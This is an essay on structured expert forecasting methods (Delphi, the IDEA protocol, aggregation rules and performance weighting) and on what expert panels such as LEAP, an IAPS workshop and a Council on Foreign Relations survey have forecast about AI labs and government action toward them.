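The Delphi method replaces the meeting with anonymous estimates, which removes the influence of the chair's rank. In the classical version, which Rowe and Wright describe, the organiser first asks the panelists which issues matter and turns their replies into a questionnaire. The panelists then give their estimates in rounds. After each round, the organiser asks only those whose answers fall outside the quartiles for their reasons. The rounds continue until the answers stop changing, and the median or mean of the last round is the forecast.

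Rowe and Wright would change one step by collecting reasons from everybody, because two people who both answer 20 per cent may have different grounds for it. In their 1996 experiment, some panelists saw only the group's averages between rounds, some saw only other people's reasons, and some saw neither before answering again. The panelists who saw reasons changed their forecasts less often than the others, but their accuracy improved most. Those who saw averages made larger changes, which mostly did not make their forecasts more accurate.

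An organiser who circulates only medians therefore risks false consensus. Dalkey (1968) reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that a wide spread of first-round answers usually narrowed with every later round. Sackman thought that much of this narrowing was conformity. He compared it with an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif, in which people in a dark room watched a fixed point of light that appeared to move. When they heard one another's estimates of the movement, their answers soon converged. Sackman also described a 1930s study in which a researcher asked people to predict the membership of the American Communist Party and gave some of them a current figure five times too high. Their predictions clustered around the false figure.

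Estimates that converge without stated reasons are a sign of false consensus. Suppose eight panelists begin at 5, 10, 10, 15, 30, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, and in the next round answer 15, 20, 20, 20, 25, 25, 30 and 35. The median is 22.5 per cent both times, but the range has shrunk from 75 points to 20. If the person who moved from 80 to 35 explains that the lab has since published a binding release procedure, the panel has learned something. If the comment box is empty or contains "closer to the group", the panel probably hasn't learned anything. To check further, an organiser could borrow the 1996 design and show half the panel the median and the other half only the reasons. If only the half that saw the median converges, the agreement is suspect.

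Panelists also drop out between rounds. If six people answer a question with 10 per cent and six with 50, the mean is 30. If three of those who said 50 then drop out, the mean falls to 23, although nobody has changed their mind. An organiser can catch this by recalculating each round's result using only the people who completed every round. LEAP, which runs repeated surveys rather than Delphi rounds, lost 23 per cent of its experts between its first and second surveys, but only 4 per cent between the second and third. Rowe and Wright think that three structured rounds are generally enough. They mention one experiment in which estimates improved until the fourth round and another in which accuracy rose until the third and then declined. If two camps still disagree for good reasons after three rounds, more rounds will mainly wear them down.

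Hurried answers are hard to notice because they look like any others. Sackman timed himself as a panelist in a Bell Canada Delphi study that had 207 questions and was supposed to take no more than an hour. He finished in 65 minutes, at 19 seconds a question, and told the organiser that he had no confidence in his answers. LEAP asks five or six questions at a time and allows 30 to 40 minutes. An organiser who records the time spent on each question can at least tell whether panelists took long enough to think about it.

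### The IDEA protocol

In the IDEA protocol (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate), participants make private estimates before and after a discussion. *A practical guide to structured expert elicitation using the IDEA protocol* (Hemming, Burgman and colleagues, 2018) gives instructions. Each participant first studies the question and answers it alone. For a quantity, such as the number of months until a lab's next major release, the organiser asks for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best estimate, and finally how confident the participant is that the truth lies between the low and high values. Asking for the extremes first discourages people from settling on a best estimate and then building a narrow range around it.

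The organiser needs to convert the ranges to the same confidence level before comparing them. For example, an expert might give a lower limit of 8 months, an upper limit of 20, a best estimate of 12, and 60 per cent confidence in the range. To get an 80 per cent range, the organiser multiplies each limit's distance from the best estimate by 80/60. The lower limit becomes 12 − 4 × 1.33, or 6.7 months, and the upper limit becomes 12 + 8 × 1.33, or 22.7 months. This method assumes that a range widens in proportion to confidence, which is crude but good enough for a graph that shows where people disagree.

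Participants then see everyone's estimates without names and discuss them, in a meeting or in writing. A facilitator asks for evidence against the prevailing view and checks that everyone understands the question the same way. Participants do not have to reach agreement. Each gives a second estimate in private, and the organiser combines these, usually by taking a simple average.

IDEA thus keeps the commission's quick correction of mistakes but doesn't require a joint verdict. Its main weakness is that the most fluent speaker may sway the others during discussion. To check for this, the organiser can compare how much each person said with how far the others moved towards that person's first estimate. If the group regularly moves towards its two most talkative members, whatever reasons they give, private voting has not protected it from their influence. The opposite failure is that nobody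 changes their estimate in the second round, either because the discussion was unnecessary or because people defended their positions instead of listening.

Anonymity is also weaker in IDEA than in Delphi. Fifteen people who follow the same few labs will often recognise a colleague by their arguments, and a current employee can't safely explain in a meeting why a launch will be late. A written Delphi suits a panel that includes current employees, if the organiser removes identifying details from their reasons. If everyone is free to talk, IDEA is probably the better choice, because lab questions depend heavily on definitions that people misread.

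### How the procedures have performed

Rowe and Wright counted 16 studies that compared Delphi with the plain average of forecasts from people who never interacted. Delphi did better in 12, worse in two and equally well in two. Only five of the 12 reported a significant gain in accuracy over the rounds, and two of these five may have analysed the same data. In another five, Delphi was better more often than not or by a margin too small to be significant. The remaining two found an advantage only under certain conditions. In one of them, Delphi improved forecasts of when an event would happen but not of whether it would. That is only one study, but it is a reason for caution when asking a panel whether a lab will keep a promise.

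Delphi did better than ordinary meetings in five studies, worse in one and about the same in two. A ninth study seemed to favour Delphi for almanac questions, which are about facts anyone could look up, and the ordinary meeting for forecasts. In their longer review, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (1999), Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi beats other structured procedures. One of these is the nominal group technique, in which participants estimate, talk and estimate again, as in IDEA. In the six comparisons of the two methods in Rowe and Wright's 2001 review, the nominal group technique did better in two, Delphi did better in one, and there was no notable difference in the other three.

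Most of these experiments tested students on simple questions and gave them only averages as feedback. Rowe and Wright argue that a properly run Delphi, with real experts and written reasons, might do better. One early study gives them some support. Staff of a computing company and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds on questions about their own fields, and less accurate on questions outside them. But the procedure Rowe and Wright describe is untested and might also do worse, so an experiment is needed to find out.

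Sackman was much harsher. After examining about 150 Delphi studies, he recommended that governments and companies stop using the method until someone had established it scientifically. He also attacked the experiments that favoured Delphi. In the best known, graduate students forecast 16 economic indicators, and the Delphi groups beat groups that met in person. Sackman pointed out that the groups meeting in person had no leader and had to spend a fixed time on each indicator, whether or not they had finished discussing it. A real committee elects a chair and spends the most time arguing about the hardest questions. He cited another study, on estimating the effort a software project would require, in which groups that met in person did substantially better than Delphi groups.

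He also doubted that experts were worth recruiting. The Bell Canada researchers had put questions about future communications in the home to 26 experts and 25 housewives, and found remarkably few differences between their answers, though this agreement doesn't show that either group was right. In a study from 1950, the better-informed half of the participants made correct short-term predictions 56 per cent of the time and the less-informed half 50 per cent, which was not a significant difference. These results count against filling a panel with eminent names, but less so against including people who know a particular lab. Nobody in 1972 had inside knowledge of the home of the future, whereas some people today know how a given lab approves a release.

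Sackman admitted that he had not surveyed all the applications, and described the unreliability of most Delphi results as "suggested, but not proven". RAND has not followed his advice. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, describe Delphi as a gold-standard approach, especially in medicine. But medical panels mostly use it to agree on recommendations, such as how to treat insomnia, and their ability to agree has little bearing on whether a panel can predict what a company will do.

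In the best-known field test of IDEA, described in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 76 people with varying knowledge of the Great Barrier Reef to eight groups. Working remotely, the groups made estimates about 14 future physical and biological events on the reef, which the researchers later scored against the results. The groups' combined estimates were almost always better than those of individuals, and second-round estimates were better than first-round ones. All the groups used IDEA, however, so the study can't show whether it works better than Delphi. Labs also differ from a reef because they may restrict what information gets out and react to forecasts about themselves. For labs, the evidence supports asking several people, letting them exchange reasons and collecting their final answers in private,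 but it doesn't support strong claims that one procedure is better than another.

### Five answers, one number

Whichever procedure the organiser chooses, the last step is to combine the panelists' answers arithmetically. Five panelists put the chance that the lab will hold its model back at 5, 10, 20, 40 and 70 per cent. The mean of their answers is 29 per cent and the median is 20 per cent. To find the geometric mean of odds, the organiser first converts each probability p to odds of p/(1 − p), which gives 0.053, 0.111, 0.25, 0.667 and 2.333. The fifth root of their product is 0.296, which converts back to a probability of 0.296/1.296, or about 23 per cent.

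The differences can affect decisions. If the decision-maker should act whenever the probability exceeds 25 per cent, only the mean is high enough to justify acting. The rules' results also change differently when one panelist's forecast becomes more extreme.

| Five answers (%) | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 10, 20, 40, 70 | 29 | 20 | 23 |
| 0.1, 10, 20, 40, 70 | 28 | 20 | 12 |
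| 5, 10, 20, 40, 95 | 34 | 20 | 31 |

The median is unaffected by the change, which makes it the safest choice when some panelists may have misread the question, typed a wrong figure or exaggerated for effect. LEAP normally reports medians. But the median also gives little weight to an extreme answer from the one person with good reason to give it, who on a lab panel may be the former employee. A trimmed mean, which drops the highest and lowest answers and averages the rest, is a compromise. Here it gives 23 per cent in all three rows.

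The mean is better than the median for a question with several mutually exclusive outcomes, such as whether a lab will stay independent, merge or come under state control, because each panelist's probabilities add up to 100 per cent and so do their means, but the medians may not. LEAP uses means for its scenario questions for this reason. But even if every panelist is well calibrated, so that events they give a 30 per cent chance happen 30 per cent of the time, the mean of their forecasts generally is not. It tends to be too far from 0 and 100 per cent.

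The geometric mean of odds is sensitive to differences between small probabilities. The arithmetic mean hardly changes if a panelist answers 0.1 per cent instead of 5 per cent, although the panelist who answers 0.1 is claiming to know much more. The geometric mean of odds suits panelists who understand probabilities and have separate information, but not careless ones, since a single answer of zero makes the result zero whatever the others think. Organisers who use it usually set a floor, such as 1 per cent, before they begin.

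None of the three rules can combine evidence that panelists keep to themselves. Suppose two panelists start from a base rate of 5 per cent. One learns that the lab has hired a large security team, the other that its board has asked for a delay, and each moves to 20 per cent. The mean, the median and the geometric mean of odds are all 20 per cent. But if the two facts are independent signs of the same outcome, each multiplies the odds by 4.75, and someone who knew both would reach 54 per cent. This is the best argument for having panelists share their reasons before the final round. Some forecasters instead use a fixed formula to push the combined figure away from the middle, but that helps only when the panelists have separate information. If both had moved to 20 per cent because they read the same newspaper article, 20 per cent would be the right combined figure.

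Whatever rule the organiser uses to combine the forecasts, they should also publish the spread. Murphy and colleagues found that about half the variation in LEAP's forecasts came from experts' individual uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts. A decision-maker can reduce disagreement by finding out what the optimists know that the pessimists don't, but if every panelist is equally unsure, only new evidence will help.

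### Weighting the better forecasters

All these rules give every panelist equal weight. Rowe and Wright recommend this because organisers rarely have a good way to identify the best panelists. Panelists' ratings of their own expertise matched their accuracy in some studies and not in others. Colleagues may be no better judges, since in the few studies where experts rated one another, the ratings correlated negatively with measured performance.

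The mathematician Roger Cooke proposed testing the experts instead. In his classical model, experts first answer calibration questions from their own field. The analyst knows the answers, or soon will, but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile, the values they think the truth has a 5, 50 and 95 per cent chance of falling below. The analyst then calculates two scores.

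Statistical accuracy measures whether the truth falls where the expert said it would. Out of 20 questions, about one true value should lie below the 5th percentile, nine between the 5th and the 50th, nine between the 50th and the 95th, and one above. Ann's counts are 2, 8, 8 and 2, and Ben's are 6, 4, 4 and 6. The analyst compares the observed shares s with the expected shares p by calculating

2N Σ s ln(s/p),

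where N is the number of questions. The result is 1.8 for Ann and 30 for Ben. A chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom gives the probability that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. It is 62 per cent for Ann and roughly one in a million for Ben, whose ranges were far too narrow.

Informativeness, the other score, rewards narrow ranges. An expert who says every release will take between one month and ten years will rarely be wrong but is of no use. The analyst measures how concentrated an expert's answers are compared with a broad background range, and multiplies the two scores to get the expert's weight. Experts below a chosen level of statistical accuracy get no weight. Even if Ben's answers were twice as informative as Ann's, Ann would receive nearly all the weight, because accuracy scores differ by factors of thousands, far more than informativeness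 scores usually do.

Real experts often resemble Ben, so a job title is evidently a poor guide to whether someone knows the limits of their knowledge. In 33 professional studies done with the model after 2006, 227 of the 320 experts had a statistical accuracy below 0.05, the usual threshold for rejecting a hypothesis, and about a third were below 0.0001. Eight of the studies had no expert above 0.05.

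Researchers disagree about how much the weights help with new questions. The weighted combination should do well on the calibration questions, since the analyst used them to set the weights. In a 2008 reanalysis, Robert Clemen therefore left out one question at a time, computed the weights from the rest, and found no reliable advantage over equal weights. Cooke objected that this test is biased, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight for the test on that question.

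Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, used 80 per cent of the questions to set the weights and the other 20 per cent to test them, over every possible split. Performance weights achieved a higher combined score than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would be very unlikely by chance. The gain came from informativeness, which was about twice as high as with equal weights, while statistical accuracy was only about 75 per cent as high. This exchange may suit someone who wants sharp estimates better than someone who mainly wants to avoid surprises. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues (2020), in *Weighting and aggregating expert ecological judgments*, added performance weights to the IDEA protocol and concluded that they can improve the result but are not guaranteed to.

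Calibration questions about AI labs are hard to write. They could ask about the capital spending that a company will report next month, the number of days between a model's announcement and its general release, or the share of authors on a lab's last major paper who have since left. Each has a definite answer that panelists are unlikely to know exactly. But many of the most relevant quantities are secret, and a current employee may already know the ones that aren't. Panelists, who are busy, must also answer ten or more extra questions. The test scores only estimates of quantities, while much of what people want to know about labs is a yes or a no. Equal weights are therefore the sensible default for a panel that meets only once. A panel that meets every few months can build a record of its own forecasts and use it to reconsider the weights later.

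### Language models as aids to a panel

Summarising 15 people's reasons between rounds is slow, and language models can do much of it. Speed and Metwally (2025), in *The Human–AI Hybrid Delphi Model*, went further and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro answer the questions alongside the experts. They first tested whether Gemini could reproduce six published expert consensus statements on subjects such as concussion, back pain and high blood pressure, using only evidence available when the experts met. Their results section reports full agreement on 38 of 40 points (95 per cent), but their discussion gives 84 per cent of 32 points, and they don't explain the difference.

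They next put 20 questions about insomnia to six specialists and to Gemini. Gemini's rating fell on the same side as the majority's on 19. On the other question, about a newer class of sleeping drug, the specialists were cautious about long-term effects, while Gemini endorsed the drug without qualification. Finally, two panels of six experienced coaches and academics, one on endurance training and one on strength training, each answered well over a hundred questions. Gemini differed from the strength panel on four of 159 topics. In the endurance study, it chose the neutral answer much less often than the panel did.

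The researchers measured agreement with experts and never checked an answer against a later event, so the study did not test forecasting. The consensus statements were published before Gemini 2.5 Pro was released, so they may have been in its training data, regardless of what evidence the researchers let it consult. The panels answered in a single round, whereas the Delphi method is defined by repeated rounds. One facilitator chose the material, prompted the model, coded everyone's reasons and decided whether they agreed. No comparison panel worked without the model, so Speed and Metwally's claim that it helped the panels cover the subject faster is untested. Both worked for Google, which funded the study and makes Gemini.

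*Real-Time AI Delphi* (2025) brings AI into real-time Delphi, a version of the method without rounds, in which panelists watch the distribution of answers change and can revise their own at any time. This saves weeks, but the order of answers matters because people who log on later see earlier answers. A model can answer within seconds of a question opening, and if human panelists see its answer before giving their own, it may influence them as the false membership figure did in the 1930s study. An organiser can avoid this by hiding the model's answer until every panelist has given a first estimate.

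The AI labs whose conduct a panel forecasts also make the best models. An organiser who asks Claude about Anthropic, or GPT about OpenAI, is consulting the company's own product, and can't easily tell whether training has biased it in the company's favour. Comparing answers about each company from several companies' models would reveal some of this bias. Running one model 20 times would not, because the runs share the model's errors, and their agreement would be no more informative than agreement among 20 panelists who had all read the same article.

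For now, language models are safest to use for work that a person can check. A model can collect the public record on a lab, spot ambiguous questions before the panel does, or summarize the panelists' reasons for the next round. Murphy and colleagues already use language models together with human judges to award prizes for the best-written reasons in LEAP. In a lab panel, each panelist should see the summary of their own argument before anyone else does, because the model might weaken or omit an awkward objection that the next round needs to consider.

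## What expert panels have forecast about AI labs

In 2025, eleven people spent three hours online estimating how likely it was that the US government, rather than a private company, would lead the project that builds the first AI system to speed up AI research tenfold. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the exercise, which followed the IDEA protocol: participants made private estimates before and after a discussion. The organisers came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, and a facilitator from RAND ran the session. The organisers published their definitions, their historical data and every participant's numbers, so readers can follow how the panel reached its forecast.

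### A government project or a private one

The organisers called the system AIR-10. It would let leading research teams develop better algorithms and new model designs ten times as fast. Faster engineering of large training runs and better chips would not count. In principle, someone could test a candidate by randomly assigning teams to work either for ten weeks without any AI released after 2022 or for one week with the new system. Judges would then compare the results without knowing which team had produced them. The organisers concede that nobody may ever run this test, in which case a group of AI experts would have to decide. The AI R&D threshold in Anthropic's safety policy is much lower, at a doubling of the pace of progress.

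To count as government-led, a project had to let the government decide when to start and stop developing the model, and the government had to acquire the finished model and choose how to use it. If the White House received daily reports on a company's training run and had the power to stop it, but the company released the model as planned, the project wouldn't count because the government never acquired the model. A law that made companies hand over a copy of any model with military uses wouldn't count either, because the government would not have controlled the model's development. Either arrangement would change a lab a great deal, so a low forecast for a government-led project does not mean that the government will leave the labs alone.

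The organisers asked participants to estimate the chance that a government-led project builds the first AIR-10, assuming that it is built in the United States by the end of 2035. A reader who thinks this assumption has only a 50 per cent chance of being true would halve the estimate to get the overall chance that a government-led project in the United States builds the first AIR-10 by then.

The organisers listed 82 candidates and invited 26, of whom 11 came. Six were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on American AI policy, with experience in the Department of Defense, a Department of Energy laboratory, the CIA, the intelligence agencies' research arm and the public-sector divisions of two large AI companies. They probably knew the government's side of such a project better than the labs'.

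After making their first estimates, participants saw a record of 35 past American innovations. The organisers had sorted these into five reference classes and calculated how often the government had led the work in each class, judging leadership by the same two conditions.

| Reference class | Why AIR-10 might belong in it | Government-led |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose technologies | It would affect many industries | 40% |
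| Ambitious science and engineering projects | It is hard to build and the return is uncertain | 63% |
| Dual-use technologies | It could do both good and harm | 57% |
| Megaprojects costing over 0.1% of GDP | It may need a vast budget | 78% |
| Historically significant AI models | It belongs to the same field | 23% |

Participants could weight the classes as they liked in an interactive tool. With equal weights, the tool gave 59 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval of 21 to 88. The plain average of the five percentages is 52, but the tool used a regression to estimate how much each feature adds. The result depends almost entirely on how much weight the AI class gets. The other four classes average about 60 per cent, so a forecaster who mixed that average with the AI class's percentage would reach 34 per cent by giving the AI class about 70 per cent of the weight. The data are also thin.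 With 35 cases in five classes, reclassifying one project could move a class's percentage by ten points.

The panel's final forecast was 34 per cent, the mean of the participants' estimates. The forecasters averaged 28 per cent and the policy experts 40. In groups this small, one or two people could account for the difference. The difference is also hard to interpret, because people who have worked in government may know what it can do or may overrate the institutions they served.

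Each participant also gave a 90 per cent interval, the range in which they thought a perfectly rational and fully informed forecaster's answer would fall. On average, these intervals ran from 11 to 61 per cent. This is very wide, but some decisions would be the same anywhere within it. For example, a company that finds it worthwhile to prepare for a government-led project at any probability above 10 per cent should prepare. The range is of little help to a company whose threshold is 40 per cent, because it includes probabilities both above and below that threshold.

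Participants' main argument for a government project was national security. Three thought a project would become more likely if China seemed close to matching or passing the United States. On the other side, four expected the government to prefer a supporting role, because it favours markets or lacks the expertise. Four also thought AIR-10 might arrive within a few years, before the government could organise a project. Three expected the government to acquire such a system after someone else had built it, which wouldn't count as a government project.

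### Five kinds of government project

The organisers then asked participants for the probability of each of five forms that a government-led project could take. These probabilities should sum to each participant's overall forecast. The sum matched the forecast exactly for seven participants, was within one percentage point for three more, and differed by eight points for the remaining one.

Participants rated a consortium, in which the government coordinates two or more labs, as the most likely form, at 14 per cent. Four participants argued that the government wouldn't want to pick a winner among the competing companies. One mentioned OpenAI's published promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI, and to start assisting that project instead. Two others doubted that the rivals could work together well.

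A contract with one private lab came next, at 9 per cent. Participants thought a lab might accept one for the money, for some legal protection, or for fear that the government would otherwise use force. They gave 4 per cent to a single government laboratory, mainly because such laboratories are far behind the companies in talent and computing power. Nationalisation also got 4 per cent, and legally compelling a private company, perhaps under the Defense Production Act, got 3 per cent.

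The 4 per cent figure for nationalisation covers only a project that begins in a private lab and moves to a government lab before it is complete. If the government took over a company before the final project began, the organisers would count that as a government laboratory. If it did so after the company had finished AIR-10, there would be no government-led project, although two participants considered a seizure at that stage more likely than one halfway through. If they are right, the chance that Washington will nationalise a lab at some point is higher than 4 per cent, but the workshop produced no estimate of it.

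Participants put the chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control the project at 46 per cent if the government led it. Multiplying this by the 34 per cent chance of a government-led project gives about 16 per cent for a military or intelligence project. Military control was much more common in the historical cases, at 77 per cent on a simple average of the classes, but the organisers calculated this only after the workshop.

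### Why discussion changed so little

Participants' first estimates predicted their last ones very well, with an R² of 0.9. R² runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much of the variation in one set of numbers can be explained by a straight-line relationship with another. It can be high even when everyone changes their estimate. If four people begin at 5, 20, 40 and 70 per cent and each goes up by ten points, R² is 1. But the organisers also report that the changes were fairly small on average. Participants became no more certain either, with an average interval 48.9 points wide at the start and 50.1 at the end.

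The historical record seems to have had more influence than other people's arguments. Eight of the 11 wrote that it led them to raise their overall forecast, and those who named a class most often mentioned megaprojects. By then they could also see one another's estimates and reasons, so their comments are the only evidence of what changed their forecasts. Their final forecasts were still far below the 59 per cent that the tool gave with equal weights.

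It is mildly reassuring that the panel didn't drift into false consensus and that readers can still see the disagreement in its results. The results are less encouraging about the benefits of discussion. Perhaps the participants already knew the main arguments, since they all had experience of researching or working on AI. The three-hour session, which also had to cover training and definitions, may also have been too short. Without a comparison group that skipped the discussion, the workshop's results can't distinguish between these explanations. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a much longer exercise by the Forecasting Research Institute, also failed to bring forecasters and experts much closer together, which is some evidence against the idea that the workshop's participants only needed more time.

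Participants did change their answers on the question about military control. Several had at first overlooked that it assumed a government-led project, so their early answers were invalid. An organiser with three hours would probably do well to spend more of that time on definitions and historical cases, and less on trying to persuade people who already understand the question.

The organisers compare their 34 per cent with a forecast on Metaculus, whose users at the time gave a 13 per cent chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI", a different and probably later milestone. Several workshop participants expected the government to take more interest in later systems, which would make the Metaculus figure higher, all else being equal. But a narrower definition of a government project could easily make it lower. In the workshop's forecast, a single government laboratory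 and mid-project nationalisation together account for 8 per cent. Adding the consortium brings the total to 22 per cent, and adding contracts and compulsion brings it to 34. Different definitions could therefore explain the whole gap, though Metaculus users may also have thought the government less likely to act.

### Hiring, valuations and very small companies

The best evidence on conditions inside companies comes from the fourth survey of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's recurring panel. The survey ran from 20 November to 20 December 2025, and the institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the main results. Panellists forecast the share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies who would have up to a year of experience. That share was 15 per cent in both 2019 and 2023, but had fallen to 7 per cent by the time of the survey.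 The median expert expected it to recover only slightly, to 7.8 per cent in 2040, while the median superforecaster expected 10 per cent.

The number of beginners hired can fall sharply even if their share of hires stays constant. In its *State of Talent Report* (2026), the investment firm SignalFire estimates that large technology companies are hiring 25 per cent fewer people than in 2019 and about 65 per cent fewer new graduates. A company that hired 1,000 people in 2019, including 150 beginners, would now hire 750, including about 52 beginners. The beginners' share would be 7 per cent, as in LEAP's baseline, though both figures may rest on the same data, so their agreement is not an independent check. If total hiring then fell by another 20 per cent and the share stayed at 7 per cent, LEAP's experts would have been right about the share, but the company would be hiring only 42 beginners.

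The panelists disagreed about causes. Some thought companies would replace junior staff with AI tools and outside contractors, while others pointed to the wider economy. The question can't separate these explanations, because both would lead to a low share. Comparing jobs that AI does well with jobs it does badly in the same companies would be more informative. The question is also only partly about AI labs, since many large technology companies do not develop frontier models. AI start-ups show signs of the same tendency. Fortune (2026) reports that their investors are funding small firms of experienced people. It also reports that the share of technology companies' employees aged 21 to 25 halved between 2023 and mid-2025.

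LEAP's panelists forecast the value of top AI companies per employee, which was $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. The median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040. This is growth of 5 to 7 per cent a year, which looks modest beside the recent rise in AI companies' valuations. But for 2026, the median expert gave a 25 per cent chance that the figure would reach $21 million or more, above the forecast for 2030, and a 25 per cent chance that it would fall to $13 million or less.

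An increase in value per employee could mean that AI is doing more of the work, or only that investors have become more hopeful. The number is also difficult to check for private companies. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, has more recent revenue figures for OpenAI and Anthropic than staff figures, so it assumes that staffing has kept growing at its average rate over the previous six months. If a lab worth $300 billion last reported 5,000 employees six months ago, it is worth $60 million per employee by that headcount. If its staff has since grown by 5 per cent a month, it now has about 6,700 employees and is worth about $45 million per employee. A forecasting question about this ratio needs to specify which valuation and which headcount will be used to resolve it.

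The third question was when at least three companies with five or fewer full-time employees would each report a valuation of $10 billion or more. The median expert gave this a 50 per cent chance of happening by the end of 2032. The public's median date was a year earlier and the superforecasters' a year later, and all three groups put the chance at 5 per cent by the end of 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute compares these answers with a prediction by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that companies of ten people worth a billion dollars would appear "pretty soon". His prediction is much easier to fulfil because it requires a valuation of $100 million per employee, whereas LEAP's question requires at least $2 billion, about 140 times the 2025 average for top AI companies. LEAP's question could also resolve yes merely because firms with hundreds of contractors kept only a handful of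 people on the payroll.

These forecasts cover a lab's size and price but very little about its culture. None of the Forecasting Research Institute's main published findings from LEAP's fourth, ninth and tenth surveys concerns who will run a lab, who will leave it or how its safety rules will change. The eighth survey, described in the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, again covered when AGI will arrive and how AI will affect society. The tenth, apparently the latest to appear, ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports its forecasts of disease, life expectancy, growth and life satisfaction. Participants in the workshop on government projects mentioned culture only as a reason for forecasts about other things. One thought that nationalisation might backfire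 if many employees resigned in protest, but nobody estimated how many would.

Public forecasting platforms can add questions faster than a recurring panel can, and some of their questions already concern the conditions in which labs operate. For example, a recent Metaculus tournament asked whether an American state or EU country would restrict the development of data centres, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) criticises the platforms for carrying only a small sample of questions of general interest. A question about turnover in one lab's security team would interest few people besides the lab's customers and regulators.

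The same essay describes specialised AI forecasters as a cheaper alternative. It reports that they now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, while a team of human superforecasters would cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. An organiser could therefore put hundreds of narrow questions about labs to several AI systems and save the human panel for questions on which the systems disagree. The systems would be less suited to conditional questions, such as "if the government takes over the lab, how many researchers will leave?" About a year before the essay, the Forecasting Research Institute found that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones, and experts consulted for the essay still considered them weaker than top superforecasters on conditional questions.

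### Restrictions on releasing a model

Panels have made more forecasts about what governments may do to the labs. LEAP's ninth survey, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave this a 50 per cent chance by 2030. The median expert gave it a 25 per cent chance by 2028 and a 75 per cent chance by 2034.

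These answers imply a chance for each period. If no government has acted by the end of 2028, the chance that one will do so in the next two years is

(0.50 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.33,

or about 18 per cent a year. For the period from the survey to the end of 2028 the same calculation gives about 11 per cent a year, and for 2031 to 2034 about 16 per cent. The experts thus seem to expect the danger of a restriction to increase soon and then to level off. A lab planning a release in 2029 should, on these numbers, treat a government ban as a serious possibility, though one that probably won't come true that year.

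Forecasters who expected an early restriction pointed out that Anthropic had voluntarily held back its Mythos model, which they took as evidence that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also cited powers under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, due to take effect in August 2026. Those who expected a later date argued that governments have less reason to intervene if labs hold back dangerous models themselves. They added that governments usually regulate how people use a product, not whether a company may publish it.

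On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. This did not resolve the question, because Anthropic had already released both models. The Forecasting Research Institute was right to apply its rule, but the episode is close to what many readers would have taken the forecast to mean. A second question about orders to withdraw or limit a released model would have covered the suspension. Withdrawals and blocked releases may also have different causes, since a government can order a withdrawal after seeing what a model does in use, but must rely on tests when it blocks a release.

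An accident could bring a restriction forward. In the same survey, the median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage. The median superforecaster said 70 per cent and the public 35. Experts and superforecasters gave even odds that such an event, if it happens, will happen by 2035, which implies a chance of roughly 31 per cent by that date for the median expert. The survey included no question on how much such an event would raise the chance of a restriction, which a lab would want to know.

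### How many labs will remain at the frontier

The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, surveyed experts about competition in AI. *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, by Brandt and Segal, reports 362 responses collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Forty-six per cent of respondents expected only two or three actors to be able to develop frontier AI in 2035, while 54 per cent expected the ability to spread to dozens of states and other actors. Few were undecided, with only 10 per cent placing themselves between 40 and 60 on a scale of 100.

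The 54 per cent is the share of respondents who thought diffusion more likely, not a probability. If every respondent had given diffusion a 51 per cent chance, that share would have been 100 per cent, even though the group considered the odds about even. LEAP's 50 per cent for a release restriction, by contrast, is the probability that a typical panelist gave.

The two ends of the scale also leave out an obvious possibility. At least four companies already compete at the frontier, so a world with two or three frontier developers would be more concentrated than the present one. A world with eight would fit neither description. Some of the apparent polarisation may come from respondents who expected something in between and had to decide which label was less wrong. (Brandt and Segal also describe the direction of the scale inconsistently, which makes the shares safer to use than the scores.)

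The share of respondents who expected concentration fell with age, from 61 per cent of those aged 35 to 49 to 53 per cent of those aged 50 to 64 and 32 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Without the oldest group, which was also the largest, the share was about 57 per cent, so whether a majority expected concentration depends on who happened to reply. The Council recruited mainly by emailing its members and a network of foreign policy institutes, and 84 per cent of those who gave their location were in North America. In international relations, 73 per cent of respondents rated themselves familiar or expert, compared with 39 per cent in AI. This makes them a good group to ask about treaties, but their view of how cheaply a newcomer could train a frontier model deserves less weight.

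More than 80 per cent of respondents expected countries' AI rules to remain fragmented in 2035. If they are right, a lab with customers in several regions will probably have to meet several sets of requirements.

Brandt and Segal also asked what would change people's estimates. More than 60 per cent said that nationalising a frontier lab, or a serious accident, would concentrate capabilities in fewer hands. More than 65 per cent thought a major open-source release would spread them. Fifty-three per cent thought a conflict between the United States and China would concentrate capabilities, and the same share thought it would fragment governance. More than 70 per cent thought a binding treaty would make governance more coherent, but 43 per cent thought it would also concentrate capabilities, perhaps because they were thinking of nuclear treaties that limit who may have a weapon.

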